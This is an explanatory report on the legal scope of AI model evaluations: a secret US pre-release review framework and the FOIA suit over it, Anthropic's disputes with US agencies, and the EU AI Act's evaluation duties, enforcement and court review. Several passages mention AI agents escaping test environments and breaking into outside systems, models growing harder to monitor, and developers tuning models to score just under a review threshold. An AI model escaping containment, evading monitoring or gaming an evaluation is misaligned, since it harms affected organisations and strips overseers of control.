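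The government finished the framework by 1 August and did not release it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over what it sees as threats to American democracy, gathered press accounts of the framework, mostly from the news site Axios, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). According to those accounts, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk, but leaves both standards unclear. The definition might cover risks other than hacking. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During it, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's own staff have restricted access to it.

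Open-source models are reportedly outside the framework. A declaration from Protect Democracy (2026) cites an article by Mark MacCarthy arguing that the review should cover open-weight models. He has a point, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. Only a check before release could therefore stop a dangerous open model from spreading.

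The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, had been publishing assessments of models. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order, though it kept testing models internally. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some of whom saw the move as a struggle between officials over who controls testing.

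### Voluntary on paper

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Protect Democracy argues that the review works as a mandate anyway. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime", and its main evidence is what happened to Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict sending goods and technology abroad, and according to the complaint the government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Bureau first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to "trusted partners" that the government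 chose but did not name, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to government-vetted partners, without any public order.

A developer that watched this would have good reason to cooperate. The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market in an afternoon. It had also made partial relief conditional on a list of approved partners, an arrangement similar to what the voluntary framework would later offer. A company about to spend heavily on a launch might prefer a thirty-day review to the risk of having its model pulled.

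The evidence for a hidden mandate is limited. The Bureau issued the directive seven weeks before the government finished the framework, so the directive cannot have been a penalty for staying out. The Bureau also used a separate legal power that it would have without the executive order. Protect Democracy gives no example of a developer that refused the review and suffered for it. The case for a hidden mandate therefore rests on incentives, and it applies mainly to the few companies whose closed models might cross the threshold. For everyone else, the scheme seems to be as voluntary as the order claims.

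Legion LegalTech sued the government over the directive on 23 June. The Bureau lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that a court had nothing left to decide. The directive seems likely to have rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which would also limit a challenge. Congress exempted decisions under that Act from the usual rules on judicial review, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers under the statute.

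### The suit for the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent the same request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public records law, to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part or considered for it, and the legal authority behind it. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, created under the same order, where the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

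The group asked the agencies to hurry, because each new model released under the framework would make the records less useful. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than twenty days, and the group appealed. On 1 September it sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. It asked for an injunction requiring them to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

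Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report that the parties filed on 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account on a small website that tracks AI disputes, lists the four remaining categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

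With its answer the government sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release (25 June to 17 September 2026) | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

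The index shows that officials were clearing partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the practice came before the written rules. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is the draft order. The index lists no document described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

### The four exemptions

In a FOIA case, the government has to justify each refusal, and the judge decides afresh whether the record can be withheld. If the government's index of withheld records and the officials' sworn statements are not enough, the judge can read the records in private. The court can also order the release of any part of a record that officials can reasonably separate from the secret parts.

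**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. The government claims in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". In August, a White House official had told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was not classified. An agency can classify a document after somebody requests it, but only under the direction of a senior official who considers that document individually, so the judge may want to know when the framework was classified. Judges usually accept the government's prediction of harm if it is logical or plausible.

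**Exemption 3** covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A framework written by officials does not obviously fit that description. Exemptions 1 and 3 sometimes raise the same question. The Justice Department (2025) summarised a ruling on intelligence records in which the judge asked, under both, whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. But the 2015 Act protects something narrower than national security, so here the government has to justify each exemption separately.

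**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside. The government argues that officials derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave to ONCD. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. A customer list probably qualifies. Protect Democracy could reply that it wants to know whom the government approved, which is an official decision rather than a company's secret.

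**Exemption 5** covers internal communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government claims privileges for advice to the President, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' advice. The draft order fits the exemption well because it is a draft and includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's legal advisers. The exemption is a poor basis for withholding the final framework, since officials had finished deliberating and had shown the rules to AI companies, which are not part of the government.

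The nearest precedent on the framework is probably *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), in which a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. Officials had circulated the directive widely within the government, and the judge refused to let the government use the privilege for presidential communications to keep it as secret law. The ruling does not bind other judges, and it would not help requesters if the government showed that the framework was properly classified.

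A news search in early December 2026 found no ruling on the exemptions. If Protect Democracy wins, the public will be able to read the framework and see which models and risks it covers.

### The argument over secrecy

The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that adversaries could work out from a published benchmark which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also use the benchmark to tune a model to score just below the threshold. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information. The list of partners is also sensitive because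 it could show attackers which companies hold a powerful unreleased model.

Hickok replies that the order provides no oversight to make up for the secrecy. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Smaller companies and researchers cannot find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Even a developer's own staff might not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearance.

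Protect Democracy asks for the procedure, the participants and the criteria for access, not the benchmarks or the threshold. The argument that disclosure would help adversaries is much weaker for this information. An attacker would learn little about the government's methods from a rule on how a company applies to become a trusted partner. The group also contrasts the review with the response to the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Evaluators still cannot tell whether the federal review tests for that kind of escape.

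Secrecy may also affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a left-right coalition wanted the government to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. Large companies that have read the rules can plan their releases around them, while smaller ones have to guess whether their next model will need a review.

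The administration has since asked companies for more outside checking. Under a separate voluntary accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors would monitor the companies' models, but the announcement gives them no role in checking the government's own review.

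### Why a direct challenge is hard

Protect Democracy needed only an unanswered request to sue for records. A challenge to the review itself would have to overcome several obstacles first.

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows review of "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. The framework seems to be finished, but because it is voluntary, it may have no legal consequences. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered recommended methods for surveying land for a rare butterfly. Builders complained that they had little practical choice but to follow the methods, but the court found no final action because the methods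 were not binding. The case is a close parallel because it also involved a government standard that companies felt they had to accept.

A challenger would prefer to rely on *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), in which the same court reviewed a guidance document on monitoring air pollution. The document included a disclaimer that it created no rights or duties, but the court looked at how officials used it and found that they treated it as binding. To use this precedent, a developer would need evidence that officials punish developers who decline a review. The withheld emails might contain such evidence, but more likely they contain only the names of partners.

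A suit under the Administrative Procedure Act must also target an agency. The President is not one, and neither are close White House advisers whose only job is to advise him. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the science office are part of the Executive Office of the President, so the government could argue that they are advisers too. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that Congress created both offices by statute. The science office has rules for handling FOIA requests, and ONCD proposed its own in March 2026. ONCD's *FOIA and Legal* page invites requests and describes the White House Office as a separate body. This makes it awkward for either office to deny being an agency in the records case, though a court could still find that the office made no final decision about a model. A designation by the Director of the NSA would be a safer target, since the NSA is part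 of the Pentagon and plainly an agency.

The challenger also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In August 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed, six to three, a suit by several states over postal ballot rules because the disputed provisions required nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch" (CyberScoop, *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*, 2026). The government could make the same point about Executive Order 14409, which instructs only agencies. A developer that joined the scheme would have agreed to the review. A security firm that failed to become a trusted partner has a better claim, because it loses early access that its rivals may get. But it may not know who was chosen or why, and the complaint argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

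Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court. This common clause stops a developer from suing because an agency broke the order, for example by keeping a model for forty days. It does not block a claim that an agency broke a statute or the Constitution.

If a case overcame these obstacles, the government could still keep much of the evidence secret. Officials can show classified material to the judge alone, or invoke the state secrets privilege to exclude it, and excluding it sometimes ends the case. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical matters, especially when national security is involved.

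One weakness in the government's position is that it has not publicly identified a statute that authorises the review. Its easiest answer is that it needs none, since any official may invite a company to cooperate, but that answer works only while the scheme is voluntary. If an agency forced a developer to submit a model, the developer would have an injury and probably a final action to challenge, and section 3(c) would prevent the agency from relying on the order for its authority.

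### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two 2026 rulings suggest how judges might treat such a dispute, though neither is an audit case. They concern the Pentagon's decisions to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of certain government contracts. The decisions followed a disagreement over Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models.

The Pentagon made its designations under two procurement laws that define the risk differently. One covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other is broader and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the first designation in the federal trial court in northern California. Its challenge to the second had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

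In August the California court found the government's actions, including the designation, "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The definition had already been central in March, when the court temporarily blocked the designation. The judge reasoned that a law about adversaries and sabotage did not let the government brand an American company a saboteur for openly disagreeing with it.

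The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one on 25 September. It also read the statutory definition closely, but the majority accepted the Pentagon's judgement about the security risk. The law that sent the case there lets the government show the judges classified evidence in private, so they could consider the secret reasons for a designation without publishing them.

Judges in both cases treated the meaning of "risk" as a legal question for them to decide, but at least in the D.C. Circuit, they were more willing to trust officials on how serious a risk was. A developer challenging its designation as having a covered frontier model would find it hard to benefit from judges' independence on legal questions, because Congress has not defined "covered frontier model." A court would have only the order's phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" to interpret, and the threshold that gives the phrase its practical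 meaning is classified.

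## How the EU decides what a general-purpose AI evaluation covers

The European Union's published rules on evaluating advanced AI models are mandatory, but the developer makes most of the initial decisions about scope. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI, can then question those decisions and run its own tests on the model, and the Commission can impose a fine. A developer that disagrees can go to the EU's courts in Luxembourg. Their case law on how far to trust officials' technical judgement comes from older disputes over customs duty, banking and cartels, and none of the rulings discussed here concerns an AI model.

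### The duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act requires providers (roughly, developers) of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

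Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" from developing, releasing or using the model.

How much a provider must test depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The AI Act's definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. The risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a provider could argue that the definition excludes even a serious harm if much weaker models also cause it.

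Article 55 does not list the risks an evaluation must cover or require an outside evaluator. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and may later be able to use harmonised standards. *Article 55* requires a provider that uses neither to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

### The code's four risks and the search for others

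Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with input from more than a thousand companies, academics and other interested parties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers evaluations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

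Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The signatory must then list other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society that its model could create, drawing on published research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and anything the AI Office or its scientific panel has told it. It considers the features of each risk, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could undo it, and then decides which risks are systemic.

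A signatory that considered only the four named risks would be taking a chance. According to Fortune (2026), a Commission statement in July added "threats to fundamental rights" to the four. Under the code, signatories look for systemic risks to fundamental rights, but they can conclude that their model creates none.

For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and runs evaluations that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to reveal behaviour nobody predicted. The signatory does not have to do any of this for a risk it rejects at the first stage. It must still describe its search for risks in a Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The AI Office can therefore see which risks the signatory considered and dismissed, but has to work out for itself which ones the signatory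 never thought of.

### When outsiders have to test the model

The code requires more than the Act does, because signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk as well as testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a reference model for that risk. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory that uses either exception must justify it in the Model Report.

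The first exception suits minor updates and would be hard to claim for a model that sets new records in hacking. The second is easier to abuse, because the signatory sets the evaluators' terms and could make them unattractive. The code limits this by requiring adequate access and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most risks, compared with the six days the Hugging Face investigators had.

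Unlike an Illinois auditor, an evaluator under the code always tests the model, though only for the risks that the company has identified.

### What the Commission's approval is worth

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code was adequate for showing compliance with the Act. For signatories, the AI Office concentrates on whether they follow the code, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

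According to the code of practice, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can still decide that a signatory followed every step but missed a risk. Following a harmonised standard would protect a provider better, because it brings a presumption of compliance. Providers outside the code, such as Meta, have to persuade the Commission that their own choice of risks is good enough.

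### How the AI Office can widen the scope

The AI Office usually starts by asking the provider for information. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

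The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, and it may evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground lets the AI Office widen the scope of an evaluation, because nothing limits the investigation to risks the provider has listed.

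The scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office can also act without an alert, and it does not have to act on the alerts it receives.

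The European Commission set the detailed rules for evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. Evaluators may ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and as much access as the provider's own employees have, which an Illinois auditor cannot count on. The provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

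The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. They must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

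If the AI Office thinks a provider should have tested for another risk, its power to order the provider to do so is surprisingly weak. The Commission can request three kinds of measure, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
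- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Article 93(1)(a) of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore has no clear power to order a provider to add a risk to its evaluations. It has to run its own tests for the risk, fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or negotiate. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding, which is probably the easiest way to widen the scope of evaluations for the next model.

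Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. These measures include keeping a model off the market.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, since Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of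 models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The first set concerned evaluation scope, since the AI Office could use the answers to see how often signatories rely on the exceptions for outside testing. The Commission has not published the answers.

In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about tests in which its models got into the systems of three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, explains that officials had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. A further round of questions followed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.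 The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only the information requests. The AI Office has not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model.

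The Commission may not be ready to run an evaluation alone. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its AI safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups, along with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

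### Does the Act reach a model under test?

Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents at all, because they happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market.

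Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. This is awkward because a duty to assess the risk of escape would begin only after the escape.

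Bloomberg's sources offered a stronger theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this, since the duty extends to risks that stem from "development". The theory works best for a model that the company was already selling, or later sold, in the EU. For a model that stayed in the lab, the Commission would have to show that internal use counts as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it does if the company uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A hacking test would fit that description only if it went wrong.

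If a dispute over what an evaluation covers reaches court, it will be about what the AI Act means, and EU judges decide such questions without deferring to the Commission.

### What a provider can take to court

A provider that receives a binding decision from the Commission has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul it. Either side can appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm.

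Under *IBM v Commission* (1981), an EU act is reviewable if it has binding legal effects that clearly change a company's legal position. The Commission had sent IBM a list of competition law objections, and IBM sued at once. The Court refused to hear the case because the document only prepared the way for a later decision, which IBM could challenge when it came.

| Step | Can the provider sue? |
|---|---|
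| The Commission decides that a model has systemic risk | Yes |
| "Simple request for information" | Unclear |
| Opening of formal proceedings, or preliminary findings | Probably not, but the provider can raise its objections against the final decision |
| Decision demanding access to a model | Probably yes |
| Interim measure keeping a model off the market | Yes |
| Fine | Yes |
| The code, or the opinion approving it | Not directly |

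The legal status of the Commission's information requests is unclear. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request and can sue only over a formal decision demanding information. But the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider could argue that even a simple request binds it.

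If a court heard such a case, the provider could cite *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). While investigating a suspected cartel, the Commission had ordered cement makers to answer a very long questionnaire. The Court of Justice annulled the order because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the Commission needed the answers. The same objection would apply if the AI Office asked for everything a provider knew about "systemic risks" without explaining which risks or why.

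An access demand is easier to challenge, because the implementing regulation makes it a formal decision and the provider risks a fine for refusing. The provider could argue that neither ground in Article 92 applied, or that the AI Office did not need the model weights to answer its question. But the evaluators might finish before the court ruled.

Other people have less chance of getting a narrow evaluation reviewed. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Insiders can use a whistleblower channel. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain under Article 89(2), and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before closing the case. They might be able to sue over the closure. A campaign group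 would probably lack standing, because the EU treaties allow a challenge to a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns the challenger directly and individually.

### Challenging the code through a national court

The code and the Commission's opinion on it are not binding, so the EU courts would refuse a direct action against them. *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), a banking case, shows an indirect way to challenge such documents. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers, and the French regulator announced that it would follow the guidelines. The French banks' federation thought the agency had exceeded its powers and asked France's highest administrative court to annul the announcement.

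The French court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which held that nobody could bring an annulment action against the guidelines because they were not binding. A national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. National law decided whether the banking federation could raise the point, so the federation did not have to meet the EU's strict rules on standing. The Court then checked the guidelines against the agency's legal powers and upheld them.

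To use this route against the code, a provider would first need a dispute in a national court, which is difficult to arrange because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Such a dispute could arise if a customer sued a provider for breaking a contractual promise to follow the code. The national judge could then ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission's opinion was valid. Asking about the code itself would be riskier, because outside experts drafted it and the Court reviews the acts of EU bodies.

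A provider can challenge the code more easily if it is fined, because it can argue in its appeal against the fine that the code misreads Article 55. If the AI Office turned guidance into a binding list of extra risks, the provider could also argue that the Commission had used the wrong legal form, as Meta and TikTok did when they challenged the EU's supervisory fee for large platforms.

### Manifest error

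When a decision depends on complex technical judgement, EU courts usually look only for a "manifest error of assessment". They check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough, and whether it can support the conclusion. If two conclusions are plausible, the courts accept the official's choice.

The courts make up for this restraint by insisting on fair procedure. The leading case, *Technische Universität München* (1991), began when a Munich university imported an electron microscope from Japan. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty only if European manufacturers made nothing equivalent. The Commission, on the advice of a group of experts, decided that an equivalent existed, so the German customs office charged duty. The university sued, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid.

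The Court held that, because it had only a limited power to review the technical comparison, the Commission had to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, let the university give its views, and explain its decision properly. The Commission had done none of these. The university wanted the microscope for work in chemistry, biology and geography, but the members of the expert group lacked the necessary knowledge of those fields and had not consulted specialists. The Commission admitted that it always followed the group's advice because it had no other source of information. The Court declared the decision invalid without ruling on which microscope was better.

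*ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023) shows a limit on judges' powers. French banks must transfer part of their customers' regulated savings to a state institution, the Caisse des dépôts. Crédit lyonnais asked the European Central Bank (ECB) to exclude these sums from the bank's leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total exposures. The ECB allowed this for 66 per cent of the money. It refused for the rest because savers might withdraw their deposits in a crisis before the Caisse returned the money, and the bank might then have to sell assets quickly.

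The General Court annulled the refusal because it found that the ECB had not properly weighed how unlikely such a run on these accounts was. On appeal, the Court of Justice reversed that ruling and dismissed the bank's case, holding that the General Court had replaced the ECB's assessment of the risk with its own.

AI evaluation resembles the banking case, because officials must use limited data to judge how likely a rare and serious event is. Providers will therefore rarely win by arguing that the AI Office overestimated a danger. The microscope case gives them better arguments, especially in the early years, when the AI Office has little experience and depends on outside experts.

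### Why fines get a fuller review

The Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Before any fine, the provider receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. An earlier draft of the rules allowed only 14 days, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. The provider can then also see the Commission's file, though its outside lawyers and experts see more of it than its own staff.

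The Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines. It can cancel, reduce or increase them, so a provider that appeals risks a larger fine. Judges review fines more closely because a fine is a punishment, and the Commission acts as investigator, prosecutor and judge. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in *Menarini v Italy* (2011), after Italy's competition authority had fined a drug company €6 million. The court held that an administrative body may impose such a penalty if an independent court can then review the case fully.

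Unlimited jurisdiction covers only the amount of the fine. Judges review the finding that the provider broke the law by checking it for errors of law and fact, and in theory they apply the manifest error test to the technical parts. But in *Chalkor v Commission* (2011), a case about a cartel fine on a Greek copper tube maker, the Court of Justice held that judges may not rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. Judges will probably examine a provider's choice of risks more closely in a case about a fine than in one about access.

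### An example: a provider leaves out a risk

Suppose an American developer with €20 billion in annual turnover has signed the code. It evaluates its new model for the four named risks and has outsiders test the model for each. While looking for other risks, it considers whether teenagers might become emotionally dependent on the model and decides that this risk is not systemic. It records the decision in two sentences in its Model Report.

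The AI Office disagrees. It asks for the company's data on long conversations and finds the answer insufficient. The scientific panel, whose members have seen similar data from other companies, sends an alert. After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office evaluates the model under Article 92, with access to the version that employees use. In simulated conversations, the model often discourages lonely teenage users from seeing their friends. The Commission finds that the company breached Article 55 and fines it €200 million, below the maximum of €600 million.

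The company sues in the General Court. Its best argument is that a systemic risk must by law be specific to high-impact capabilities, and teenagers also became attached to much weaker chatbots. The Commission would reply that the newest models hold longer and more persuasive conversations, and that the definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's reach. The court would decide what "specific" means without deferring to the Commission. If it agreed with the company on this point, it would annul the fine, however good the Commission's evidence was.

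The company's second argument is that the evaluation was wrong, and it submits a study of real users that found no harm. The judges would not choose between the study and the simulations if both were credible, and after *Crédit lyonnais* the General Court would be reluctant to assess the risk itself. The company would do better to show that the Commission ignored the study, or that none of the evaluators knew anything about adolescent psychology, which would resemble the failure in the microscope case. If that worked, the Commission could repeat the evaluation with better experts and fine the company again. It has five years to impose a fine, and that period is suspended while a court case is pending.

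The company would also argue that it followed the code. That would not prevent a finding of infringement, but it could help to show that the company was not negligent, and the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. The two sentences in the Model Report would then be important evidence. The company would have a fair defence if it had investigated the risk and written down a reasoned conclusion, but not if it had ignored a warning from the AI Office, because the code requires signatories to consider such information. If the court found only slight negligence, it could uphold the finding of infringement and reduce the fine.

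A signatory that left out cyber offence would have a much weaker case than one that left out emotional dependence, since the code names cyber offence as a risk and the signatory promised to assess it. Even after winning in court, the Commission may not have the power to order the company to test its next model for emotional dependence. Without it, the Commission would have to rely on the threat of another fine, or on a commitment that the company agreed to make binding.

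## Technical standards for high-risk AI and the EU cigarette-testing case

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in what the EU AI Act leaves open for high-risk AI systems, as the code of practice does for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that selects job applicants, marks exams, scores people for credit or helps the police, and AI used as a safety part in products such as medical devices. The Act sets broad requirements for these systems. For example, a system needs an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its provider must test it against metrics that suit its intended purpose, but the Act does not specify which metrics to use or what score is good enough. The Commission has handed most of the work of setting such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations with members in 34 European countries.

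### How a standard gets its legal effect

The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request, which they can accept or refuse. A committee of experts, many of whom work for companies, writes the drafts, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission then checks whether the finished text covers the legal requirements and, if it does, publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Publication triggers the presumption of compliance, but only for the requirements the standard covers.

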